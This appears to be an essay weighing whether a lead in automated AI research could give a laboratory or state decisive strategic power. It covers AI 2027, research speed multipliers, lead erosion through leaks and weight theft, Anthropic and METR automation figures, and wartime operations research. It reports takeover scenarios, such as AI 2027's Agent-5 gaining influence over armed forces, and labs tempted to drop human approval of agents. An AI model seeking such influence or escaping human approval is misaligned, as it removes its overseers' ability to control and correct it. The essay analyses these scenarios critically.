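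Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the disagreement depends mainly on AI self-improvement, and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay barely mentioned it. They reply that he doesn't address their argument, but concede in a note that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves self-improvement. Thompson, a journalist who counts the essay among the best writing on AI, also sees self-improvement as the main challenge to it.

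Most of their evidence concerns customers who can say no, so it applies less well to strategic power. A laboratory can use its own model to improve that model without persuading anyone else to adopt it, and the target of a cyberattack doesn't have to adopt anything. A hospital's caution about adopting AI protects its patients from unreliable products, but it doesn't stop an attacker whose AI has found a flaw in the hospital's computers.

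Narayanan and Kapoor separately argue that people can guard against dangers like these by controlling AI systems, without first making the systems' goals match their own. They say this doesn't even seem particularly hard. They note that a reader can accept their economic argument and reject this one. Even if the control argument is right, it covers systems that disobey, not attacks that a government orders. Their economic argument is strongest where a route to power needs many people's cooperation, as in equipping an army or building thousands of factories.

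In a related argument, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding holds that great powers rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but on Ding's account the United States pulled ahead because it had a wider pool of engineers who could put new machine tools to use. UBS, the Swiss bank, applies his theory to AI for investors, focusing less on frontier models than on "skill infrastructure", the education and training that let ordinary firms use a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor name Ding as an influence, so their argument and his do not independently support each other.

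In a 2018 article on military power, the political scientist Horowitz compared AI with the combustion engine and electricity. He thought commercial development might spread military uses of AI quickly and so limit the advantage of moving first.

Ding's theory explains who leads after decades of adoption. The claim that strategic power can grow without the wider economy concerns months or a few years. A leader who could freeze rivals' technology, as Pimpale's test requires, would interrupt the slow process of adoption before it determined who leads. But the American atomic monopoly, the nearest historical case, ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Anyone who expects the first inventor of superintelligence to do better has to explain what it could do that the United States could not or would not do then.

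### Armed forces have weak links too

To sink a ship, a force has to find it, have a missile within range, have a crew who can fire the missile, and receive an order to fire. Suppose these four tasks have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If AI improves the finding of targets by a factor of x, the force's output becomes 4x/(3x + 1) times its original level. This never exceeds 4/3, so even perfect knowledge of where every enemy ship is would increase output by at most a third.

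The elasticity is invented, and Coey's point about substitutes also applies, since a drone might not need the crew. Even so, an objection that fails against power in general can hold for a particular route to it. For example, a shortage of missiles is strong evidence about whether a country can win a war, even though the country's total output may not be.

Each route to power requires different inputs besides AI. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, told Rodriguez in an interview that logistics constrain physical warfare, while cyberwarfare takes place in AI's native environment and already moves at machine speed. An AI adviser has influence only if an official will act on its advice. A stagnant economy could contain everything necessary for a cyberattack, but a drone swarm requires motors and batteries, which even a booming economy might lack.

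### Alternatives or stages

Kokotajlo lists many scenarios in which power comes before economic growth, and argues that having so many makes it more likely that at least one will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor see a series of steps, each of which is a chance to intervene. The likelihood of dominance therefore depends largely on whether any one of several routes would be enough, or whether there is a single route whose stages must all succeed.

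The chance of dominance depends heavily on whether any one route is enough or all of them must work. Suppose there are four routes, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of working. If any one is enough, the chance of dominance is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. If all four must work, it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

Cyber operations, new weapons and political influence are partly alternative routes to strategic power. Most new weapons must first be produced and adopted by the military, while better analysis mainly improves the odds of the other routes. A company may first need its government's permission or protection, but a state project may have that authority from the start. Nuclear deterrence is an obstacle to any route that ends in an open threat to a nuclear power, though perhaps not to one that ends in a treaty or a captured government. Success on one route can also provide a step that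 another requires. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5's political influence gets it into the armed forces and the factories.

The routes also aren't independent, because they may all fail together if the government shuts the laboratory down or a rival steals the weights and catches up. If the chance of avoiding such a common failure is 50 per cent, the 59 per cent falls to about 30, and adding more routes can't raise the total above 50. Every route requires the lead to last long enough for its holder to finish.

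## How large a research lead is, and how long it lasts

Whether two months is long enough depends on how fast the leader is working and how much of that speed its rivals share.

### Turning months into years

Multiplying a lead by the progress multiplier gives the effective lead, meaning the amount of ordinary, human-paced progress between the two laboratories:

effective lead = lead in months × progress multiplier

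In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent in August 2027 and has a research speed multiplier of 25. Its effective lead is 2 × 25 = 50 months, or about four years.

Four years is a high estimate of the gap in algorithms. OpenBrain's multiplier was only 10 in June, so it made less than 50 months of ordinary progress in the two months since. And if the lead is the time DeepCent needs to catch up, it should be converted at DeepCent's own multiplier of 10, which makes two months of work equal to 20 months of ordinary progress. The gap is therefore between about two and four years.

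Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison calls for 20 to 30 years. Dividing those years by the lead gives the multiplier the leader would need.

| Lead | Multiplier needed for 20 years | Multiplier needed for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7 | 10 |
| 1 year | 20 | 30 |
| 6 months | 40 | 60 |
| 2 months | 120 | 180 |
| 1 month | 240 | 360 |

A multiplier of roughly 7 to 30 would be enough to make the leads of one to three years in his main argument worth decades. *AI 2027* assigns a superhuman AI researcher a multiplier of 25, which is in that range. A two-month lead would need a multiplier of 120 to 180, more than double Agent-4's 50 but far below the 2,000 assigned to superintelligence. So a two-month lead could be worth decades only if the leader got most of the way to superintelligence before anyone caught up.

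The multiplication also fails once the easy progress runs out. *AI 2027* gives the example of a field in which human researchers would hit diminishing returns and physical limits after another 5 to 10 years. At a multiplier of 100, AI systems would hit the same limits after 18 to 37 days. A two-month lead at that speed would equal almost 17 years of research at the human pace, but the field has only 5 to 10 years of progress left, so the leader slows down at the limits and its rival catches up.

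### Algorithms are not weapons

These are all years of progress in AI algorithms. The coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, as Situational Awareness describes, was in guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. For a lead in algorithms to become a lead in military technology, AI systems would have to be about as good at weapons engineering as at AI research, weapons testing would have to speed up too, and someone would have to build the weapons.

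Skill at AI research may not carry over easily to military work. AI research suits AI systems because much of it is code that a computer can run and score within hours. Even within AI research, "research taste" (the judgement of which experiments are worth doing) lags behind coding in the scenario, because feedback is slower and data scarcer. Military work can provide even less feedback, since a submarine design takes years to test and a war plan may never be tested.

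Testing limits the speed-up even if the skill does carry over. Suppose, as an invented example, that physical tests AI can't speed up take a tenth of a weapons programme's time, and AI does everything else 25 times faster. The programme then takes 0.1 + 0.9/25 = 0.136 of its former time, so it runs about 7 times as fast, and a two-month lead is worth 15 months. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the programme would run only 10 times as fast. On that same assumption, tests could take up at most 5 per cent of the original programme for a one-year lead to be worth 20 years, and less than 1 per cent for a two-month lead to be worth as much. A small share of slow work is therefore enough to remove most of the effective lead.

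### Kokotajlo's argument, and his retraction

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued in "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage" that a single project could get far enough ahead to gain such an advantage even in a soft takeoff, though many people thought this impossible. By a soft takeoff he meant a change like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster and spread over many projects. He later restated his reasoning in "Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA" and explained why he had come to think it was wrong.

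Kokotajlo thinks a 30-year technological lead was probably not enough to conquer the world for much of history, but has been enough since the Industrial Revolution. If the lead needed shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, then 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a soft takeoff. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today, so a project that started with one and held it for a few years would have a reasonable chance of a decisive strategic advantage. No country gained such an advantage during the Industrial Revolution, he suggests, because spies had decades to steal from an entire economy, whereas one company might keep its secrets for the few years that matter.

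He confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project finds 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, it is three years ahead. If research everywhere then speeds up tenfold, its rivals find 1,000 ideas a year and need less than four months to find those 300. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 ideas that its rivals lack. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leading project produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

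One commenter thought the central claim still held. Kokotajlo replied that the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because a decisive advantage is harder to gain when progress is more widely spread. But he thought a single corporation would probably have enough for one if 30 per cent of strategically relevant research happened inside it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

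Another commenter pointed out that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as the technology. A project could then accumulate more ideas between leaks. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but couldn't say whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. Paul Christiano, whose picture of the future the 2019 post had taken as its premise, accepted that a major world power might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he had never imagined a company fighting the American government, only taking it over from inside.

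None of this is based on measurement, and Kokotajlo calls his 0.3 to 3 years a guess. But the retraction matters for *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain's speed-up comes mostly from models that nobody else has. If its rivals had similar models, OpenBrain's two-month lead would matter much less. The case for a lasting lead therefore depends on one laboratory having a much higher multiplier than the others.

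### How far automation has got

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI doing AI research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At that level, the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates in more than 90 per cent of the work, and Anthropic found no area in which it was fully autonomous.

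Anthropic compiled the 26 per cent figure itself from internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks. The figure also does not measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

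Speed-ups on single tasks look much larger. Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview, then unreleased, had made the code run about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. But *When AI builds itself* (2026), the Anthropic report that includes the test, doesn't separate gains due to AI improving AI from gains due to more compute, more data and human-led research.

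The speedup for the laboratory as a whole is much smaller. Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to staff, compute figures and results from unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research,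 though this estimate was very uncertain, and found that growth in compute did not explain the acceleration.

The estimate could be too high or too low. The index METR used covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed progress up further. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. The estimate is also harder to check than usual, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it would help competitors.

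Still, the 1.9 figure can be compared with the *AI 2027* scenario. AI's four-fifths share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would raise overall progress to about 1.7 times the old pace. If half of normal progress comes from algorithms, as Kokotajlo and colleagues assume, that implies an algorithmic multiplier of about 2.4. *AI 2027* gives a multiplier of 2 for the last version of Agent-1 and 3 for Agent-2 in January 2027. That would put Anthropic roughly on the scenario's schedule, though METR's range is wide enough that it could be well behind or somewhat ahead.

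Being on schedule in 2026 is weak evidence about the steep part that follows. With an overall speed multiplier of 1.9, a one-year lead amounts to just under two years of progress at the normal speed, and a laboratory would need to be more than ten years ahead to match the lead in the Gulf War. The claim about dominance holds only if the multiplier rises tenfold or more.

Human involvement is one thing that still slows AI research. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants and that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, although it saw signs that these might soon matter more. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a company study in which AI agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Taken literally, this means that agents that never waited could work five times as many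 hours with the same model. A laboratory in a hurry would be tempted to stop requiring human approval, but it would then know less about what its agents were doing.

Experts disagree about whether any of this will lead to a runaway acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University centre, describes that disagreement but says automated AI research could be a source of major strategic surprise. Some researchers regard this automation as an ordinary extension of the software tools they already use.

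### What wears a lead away

Public rankings suggest that today's leads are small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives March 2026 scores from Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The scores work like chess ratings, so the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 53 per cent of the time. They would prefer it to the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had 1,424 points, about 61 per cent of the time. In September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 points on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests.

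Models with open weights, which anyone can download, are further back. Stanford HAI puts the best closed model 3.3 per cent ahead of the best open one in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. A gap in test scores doesn't convert neatly into months. Scott Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), put the lag at a year or two and argued that it would make open models irrelevant as a check on the leader. If the intelligence explosion takes only a year or two, by the end of it open models will be only somewhat better than the best models were at the start.

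These rankings leave out the models that laboratories keep in-house. The small public leads are good evidence that several companies know how to build nearly equivalent models, but weaker evidence about a lead that a laboratory wanted to hide.

Competitors close gaps partly by trying harder. Situational Awareness notes that OpenAI looked far ahead when it released ChatGPT in late 2022, but that Google was competing seriously a year and a half later. Copying is even faster, and the essay gives the example of Yi-34B, a Chinese model that seems to use the design of Llama 2, an American open model, with a few lines of code changed.

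Employees can also leak secrets. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff go to parties and share houses with employees of other AI companies, and many of the company's algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. The government responds by requiring security clearances, which sideline or remove some staff but still miss a spy. Such restrictions would set back a company more if it relied more on its human researchers.

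A rival that stole the leading laboratory's model weights could close the whole gap at once. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could trivially infiltrate them. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain's security in early 2026 can stop only low-priority attacks by capable hacking groups, and protection against states is still a distant prospect. Aschenbrenner's warning and the *AI 2027* forecast don't document actual thefts, but both imply that a state that badly wanted the weights could probably get them.

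Even with Agent-2's weights, DeepCent works at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half the compute. At that pace, a thief that has just drawn level falls another month behind with every month that passes, so the lead grows again after the theft. In the scenario, though, DeepCent is only two months behind six months after the theft, with help from the spy. Aschenbrenner fears that a thief that takes fewer precautions could get through the intelligence explosion first. The Soviet Union, by contrast, tested its first bomb four years after the Americans despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project.

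### The price of keeping a model in-house

The obvious way for a laboratory to protect its lead is to keep its model private. Alexander expects laboratories to release few models in the middle of an intelligence explosion, because they would rather use the resources to speed up their research. Chips that are serving customers can't be used for research at the same time.

But a project that keeps its AI to itself gives up the sales that help pay for its chips. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on compute. Without sales, investors or a government would have to provide nearly all of that $40 billion. Christiano's main objection to the 2019 argument was that a project that trades its inventions can buy what it needs from everyone else and reinvest the proceeds, so one that hoards them should fall behind. Kokotajlo thought rich backers could fund a project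 that hoards for some years, as they have funded loss-making AI companies before. If AI were already expanding the economy very fast, though, those backers might soon be poor compared with people who had invested in the boom.

Laboratories can partly avoid the choice by selling access to a model on their own servers without giving anyone the weights, or by selling a weaker version and keeping the best one. In AI 2027, OpenBrain does both when it releases Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 and a tenth of the price. The release brings in money and shows competitors roughly what is possible, but not how to do it.

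Keeping a model in-house also means that fewer outsiders test it. A week before releasing Agent-3-mini, OpenBrain gives it to external evaluators, and one finds that with some further training it is alarmingly good at helping amateurs design a biological weapon. Agent-3 gets no outside check. OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment, so the British government learns nothing about Agent-3. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can let evaluators in without releasing a model, though Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public would see.

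Without outside testing, a laboratory is more likely to miss faults in the system it relies on for its lead. Finding and fixing those faults also takes time. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to be able to use part of its lead for safety, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. AI 2027 gives its fictional laboratory, OpenBrain, a two-month lead in August 2027.

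## Better analysis of existing forces: operations research and systems analysis

The quickest military use of a research lead would probably be advice. AI systems that reason better than any staff officer could tell an armed force how to use the ships, aircraft and missiles it already has. Human scientists did something similar during the Second World War, when Britain and the United States attached small groups of them to military headquarters. Their record gives some idea of how much power better analysis yields by itself.

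The scientists called this work operations research. *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) defines it as a scientific method of giving executives a quantitative basis for decisions about the operations they control. The book's simplest example is a queue of soldiers waiting to clean their mess kits. The field station had two tubs for washing and two for rinsing, but washing took three times as long as rinsing. A scientist suggested using three of the four tubs for washing and one for rinsing. That should have let 50 per cent more soldiers through, and on most days the queue disappeared.

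### Convoy size

In 1942 German submarines were sinking many Allied merchant ships in the Atlantic. Many ships crossed in convoys escorted by a few warships. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who became the Admiralty's head of operational research that January, compared the losses from convoys of different sizes. According to a book review from the Naval Submarine League, he found that convoys lost nearly the same number of ships whatever their size, which contradicted Royal Navy doctrine.

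*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of a US Navy report, gives similar results for 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average number of escorts | Average ships sunk per convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 |

Suppose 180 ships have to cross. If they sail in nine convoys of 20 and U-boats sink an average of 0.9 ships per convoy, they lose about eight ships, or 4.5 per cent. If they sail in three convoys of 60 and U-boats sink one ship per convoy, they lose three, or 1.7 per cent. In general, if every convoy loses L ships regardless of its size n, the share lost is L/n, so tripling the size of the convoys cuts the share to a third.

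Morse and Kimball point out that the effect of convoy size was easy to miss. The useful measure was the percentage lost of all the ships that crossed. The number of ships sunk per attack was no different for large and small convoys, so someone who looked only at that figure might conclude that size didn't matter.

Large convoys are easier to see, but not in proportion to their size. The US Navy's analysts assumed that the range at which a U-boat could detect a convoy of n ships grew roughly as n^(1/3). Grouping the ships also divides the number of separate targets by n, so the number of contacts falls to n^(1/3)/n, or n^(−2/3), of what it would be if the ships sailed alone. For convoys of 64 ships, that is one-sixteenth. Once a U-boat was close enough to fire, its torpedoes could cross only three or four columns of ships.

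Merging convoys also pools their escorts. Weapons and Warfare gives the Admiralty's old rule as 3 + N/10 escorts for a convoy of N ships, or five for a convoy of 20. Three such convoys sailing together would have 15 escorts, whereas the rule would give a convoy of 60 only nine. Morse and Kimball found that the number of merchant ships sunk per attack was roughly inversely proportional to the number of escorts, while the number of U-boats sunk was directly proportional to it. Tripling the escorts would therefore sink nine times as many U-boats for each merchant ship lost.

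The number of ships sunk per attacking U-boat was only roughly inversely proportional to the number of escorts. In the US Navy chapter's figures for 1941–42, each attacking U-boat sank an average of 0.88 ships when convoys averaged 3.4 escorts and 0.34 when they averaged 11.1. The second figure is 39 per cent of the first, whereas inverse proportion predicts 31 per cent. According to the chapter, losses were also too few for the results to be unquestionably statistically significant. Before making his recommendation, Blackett asked himself what size of convoy he would want his own children to cross in.

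The authorities accepted the advice and enlarged the convoys. According to Morse and Kimball, attacking them eventually became so unrewarding that the U-boats went elsewhere, which contributed to the turning point in the Battle of the Atlantic. Escort carriers and better radar came into use around the same time, so larger convoys explain only part of the change.

### Depth charges

Early in the war, British aircrews usually set their depth charges, bombs that explode under water, to go off at 100 to 150 feet. Lancaster University explains that planners had calculated how deep a U-boat could dive between seeing the aircraft and the explosion. But if a U-boat has had time to dive that deep, the aircrew no longer knows where it is. A U-boat on the surface is much easier to aim at, but a charge that explodes 100 feet below does it little damage.

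Scientists at Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that fought U-boats, analysed its attacks up to August 1941. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), they found that only about 1 per cent had definitely sunk a U-boat and another 2.5 per cent probably had. In about 40 per cent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. The scientists estimated that such a U-boat was about ten times as important a target as one that had been under water longer.

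Coastal Command first compromised on 50 feet, then changed the setting to 25 feet after a year of argument and another numerical analysis. Morse and Kimball say the analysts had expected this last change to at least triple the chance of success, and that attacks were more than twice as effective within a few months. Getting the same improvement from a bigger explosive charge would have taken years and cost millions of dollars.

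By 1944 about 40 per cent of attacks on visible U-boats were lethal, up from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941. The scientists claimed a share of the credit, though they weren't the first to see the problem. A paper written in December 1939 had already stressed how many U-boats were on or near the surface when aircraft attacked.

### The Bay of Biscay

Most U-boats reached the Atlantic from ports in occupied France by crossing the Bay of Biscay, where Coastal Command's aircraft searched for them. The number of sightings alone was a poor guide to how well the crews were doing, because it also depended on how long they flew and how many U-boats were there. Morse and Kimball therefore use the sweep rate, which is the area one aircraft effectively searches in an hour:

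sweep rate = (sightings ÷ hours flown) ÷ (U-boats present ÷ area searched)

In a hypothetical month, crews fly 4,000 hours over the Bay's 130,000 square miles, an average of ten U-boats are present, and the crews make 90 sightings. The sweep rate is (90/4,000) ÷ (10/130,000), or about 290 square miles an hour. The actual rate in the first half of 1942 was around 300. In theory, an aircraft flying at 150 knots whose crew could see 10 miles to either side should have covered 2 × 10 × 150 = 3,000 square miles an hour, ten times the actual rate. U-boats stayed submerged for much of the day, which could account for a factor of five. That left a factor of about two to be explained by tired lookouts and other faults on the British side.

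The sweep rate then rose and fell as each side responded to the other. In spring 1942 British aircraft with radar and searchlights began attacking at night, and the rate rose. The Germans fitted their U-boats with receivers that could detect the radar, and the rate dropped to about a fifth of its previous level. Early in 1943 the British introduced a radar with a shorter wavelength, which the receivers couldn't pick up, and by midsummer the rate had recovered. The Germans then sent out fewer U-boats and kept them submerged as much as possible until new receivers were ready in the autumn, when the rate fell again.

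Analysts also compared the Bay patrols with other uses of the same aircraft. Morse and Kimball give these estimates for the last six months of 1942 (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft).

| Use of aircraft | Ships saved per 100 sorties |
|---|---|
| Escorting only convoys under threat | About 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting all convoys all the time | About 3 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | About 1 |

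For example, the analysts estimated the value of bombing U-boat bases from photographs, which suggested that 1,100 sorties had done enough damage to keep U-boats in port for a total of 15 months. A U-boat on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids saved 15 × 0.8 = 12 ships, or about one per hundred sorties. Escorting threatened convoys was by far the best use of aircraft, but only if the Command knew which convoys were under threat.

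### What the analysts needed

Coastal Command's research section never had more than about 25 members, though six of them were or later became Fellows of the Royal Society. The armed forces supplied almost everything else they needed.

Analysts needed records of what crews had done. In a 1941 note that the Air Ministry reprints, Blackett wrote that secrecy generally kept these records from the establishments that developed weapons, and that operational staffs often didn't know what their own forces were achieving. Morse and Kimball describe a coastal region where most sightings of U-boats were close to shore, but only because nearly all the flying was. An hour of flying far out to sea produced about ten times as many sightings as an hour inshore. Going by the number of sightings alone, planners might have sent even more aircraft inshore.

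They also needed someone who would act on the results. In the First World War a naval reserve officer called Appleyard, an electrical engineer in civilian life, mathematically analysed how to defend ships in convoy. According to *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, his analysis was printed in early 1918 but nobody heeded it. It was still in the Admiralty's vaults after the Second World War.

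The advice worked best when it needed only existing forces and equipment. Bomber Command's scientists thought that many aircraft caught fire because fuel vapour exploded in partly empty tanks, and that nitrogen in the tanks could prevent this. In April 1943 the Command demanded a nitrogen system for all its four-engined bombers. Although the work had the highest priority, the first aircraft with the system didn't fly on operations until April 1944, and the system still had defects. The Air Ministry says there was little further progress by the end of the war.

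Finally, the analysts needed many similar events with results they could measure soon afterwards. Air patrols and bombing raids provided these, but large battles were too rare and too complicated. Morse and Kimball thought that strategy and tactics "in the large will always be an art", which analysis could improve as physiology had improved medicine.

Even under good conditions, the scientists could only make recommendations. At one meeting where the research section had no representative, officers chose a substitute for the 250-pound depth charge. The Air Ministry calls that decision almost certainly a mistake.

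### From using forces to choosing them

After 1945 analysts increasingly studied which forces to buy and where to put them, work that became known as systems analysis. *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (Schlesinger, 1967) describes it in the abstract as rigorous and, ideally, quantitative thinking about what a course of action would gain and what resources it would use.

The best-known early example came from RAND, a research organisation working for the US Air Force. RAND began studying bomber bases in 1951 to answer questions from the Air Staff, and sped up the work the next year at the request of General Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) considered each base's distance from its targets, from good entry points into enemy defences, from its supplies and from places where the enemy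 could launch an attack. A base near the Soviet Union shortens the bombers' flight but is easier to attack, so a plan that looks cheap because it saves fuel might lose most of its bombers on the ground. The study favoured keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases mainly for refuelling, and the Air Force largely followed this advice.

RAND's analysts had good access to the people they advised, as Coastal Command's scientists did, but they had no nuclear wars to learn from. They had to calculate how many bombers an attack would destroy, and were never able to check the result against a real battle. Their conclusions could also go out of date quickly. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be entirely ineffective against intercontinental ballistic missiles, which the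 Soviet Union might have by the end of the decade.

Robert McNamara, who became US defense secretary in 1961, brought systems analysis into the centre of the Pentagon. His department adopted a planning-programming-budgeting system, which DonVito (1969), in *The Essentials of a Planning-Programming-Budgeting System*, describes as a way to base decisions about programmes on analysis and connect them to the budget. It let officials compare, for example, the Air Force's land-based missiles with the Navy's submarine-launched ones as alternative ways of doing the same job. Alain Enthoven, who ran the systems analysis office, later wrote an account of the system and the controversies about it with a colleague, Enthoven and Smith (1971), in *How Much Is Enough?*

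Before this, according to American Heritage, officials had settled such questions by intuition, bargaining between the services and congressional politics. The magazine credits McNamara's young advisers, the "Whiz Kids", with contributing to important decisions on military spending, but says their methods and occasional lack of tact made them enemies. McNamara refused to put the B-70 bomber into production, for example, although the Air Force and its supporters in Congress wanted it. Some resistance was probably unavoidable, because a study that favours the Navy's missiles over the Air Force's may cost the Air Force money, whereas during the war everyone on the Allied side had wanted fewer ships sunk.

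### Counting the wrong thing in Vietnam

The Vietnam War had no front line whose movement would show who was winning, so American commanders relied heavily on counts of enemy dead. Units had an incentive to exaggerate these counts, but even accurate ones would have been misleading, because North Vietnam could replace many of its losses and was willing to fight for longer than the American public would support the war.

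Morse and Kimball describe a similar mistake about anti-aircraft guns on British merchant ships. The guns seemed hardly worth installing because they brought down the attacking aircraft in only about 4 per cent of attacks. But their purpose was to protect the ships. When analysts compared ships that fired their guns with ships that didn't, they found that gunfire spoiled the attackers' aim and more than halved a ship's chance of being sunk.

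Analysts had a better measure for the guns, because a navy can count how many of its own ships sink. No count could show how long North Vietnam's leaders would keep fighting, and more computing power would only have produced body counts faster, without making them a better guide to when those leaders would stop.

Good analysis didn't necessarily change the war either. By 1967 McNamara's systems analysts were arguing that sending more American troops would not wear the enemy down, because the enemy could limit its losses by choosing when to fight. But the analysts didn't command the forces in Vietnam or set the war's aims.

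### What far more and faster analysis could add

Instead of 25 scientists, an armed force might have thousands of copies of an AI model studying every patrol, workshop and supply depot. It might also avoid long delays like the year of argument over depth settings. In a report quoted by Morse and Kimball, Admiral Ernest King, the wartime head of the US Navy, said that whichever side countered a new technique before the enemy had perfected it had a "decided advantage".

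But faster analysis saves only the time spent working out what to do. In 1943 the Germans knew they needed receivers for the new British radar, but design and manufacturing problems delayed the receivers until the autumn. Even if the Germans had worked out what to do instantly, they would still have had to make and install the receivers.

Existing equipment also limits the gain. Morse and Kimball's rule of thumb was that if actual performance was within a factor of three of the theoretical best, improving the details was unlikely to make much difference. In the Bay of Biscay, perfect lookouts and maintenance might have doubled the sweep rate, but the rest of the gap was due to U-boats staying under water. Once 40 per cent of attacks on visible U-boats were lethal, no improvement could raise that more than 2.5 times, whereas the rise from 2 or 3 per cent had been at least 13-fold. Modern forces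 may be making large mistakes that nobody has noticed, but we can't tell from the wartime cases how many.

Analysis is also limited by the number of past events available to study. The US Navy's data on attacks by groups of U-boats included only two on convoys of 55 ships or more. A better analyst could learn more from each attack, and exercises or simulations could help, but a simulation depends on assumptions about what the enemy will do. *Report No. 51*, the Navy report that includes the convoy chapter, says that its principles strictly apply only to the conditions of the Second World War, although its methods are more widely useful.

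Some systems are hard to predict even with excellent data. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small error in measuring the starting conditions grows exponentially. If an error starts at size e and doubles every d days, it reaches size E after:

d × log₂(E/e) days

If a forecast's errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Wars may not follow this formula, but small accidents can change the course of a battle, and nobody can measure all of them in advance.

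An opponent can also make itself unpredictable on purpose. Suppose a U-boat has to surface either by day or by night, and the aircraft hunting it can search at only one of those times. If the captain decides by tossing a coin, the aircraft have only a 50% chance of searching at the right time, however good their planners are. To do better, they need more aircraft, better equipment or information about what the captain chose.

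Better analysis can't settle what a force should try to achieve, either. Convoys make ships safer but slow them down, because each ship waits in port for the others and then sails at the group's speed. In one example from the US Navy chapter, ships sailing alone deliver more cargo in total than convoys only if the war lasts less than about seven months. Someone has to estimate how long the war will last and decide how many sailors' lives a faster delivery is worth.

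The benefits of better analysis also go mainly to whoever commands the forces. The scientists helped the Allies win the Battle of the Atlantic, but this gave them no control over the Allied navies. They also could not keep their methods to themselves. The US Navy set up its own group after reading a paper by Blackett, and RAND taught systems analysis to senior officers in short courses and then published the lectures. Germany had no equivalent organisation during the war, so the Allies kept their advantage over it even as they shared the methods among themselves. A laboratory that sold superhuman military advice could make its government much stronger against rivals, but it would have little power of its own unless officials came to depend on that advice.

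## Cyber operations: a route that needs no factories

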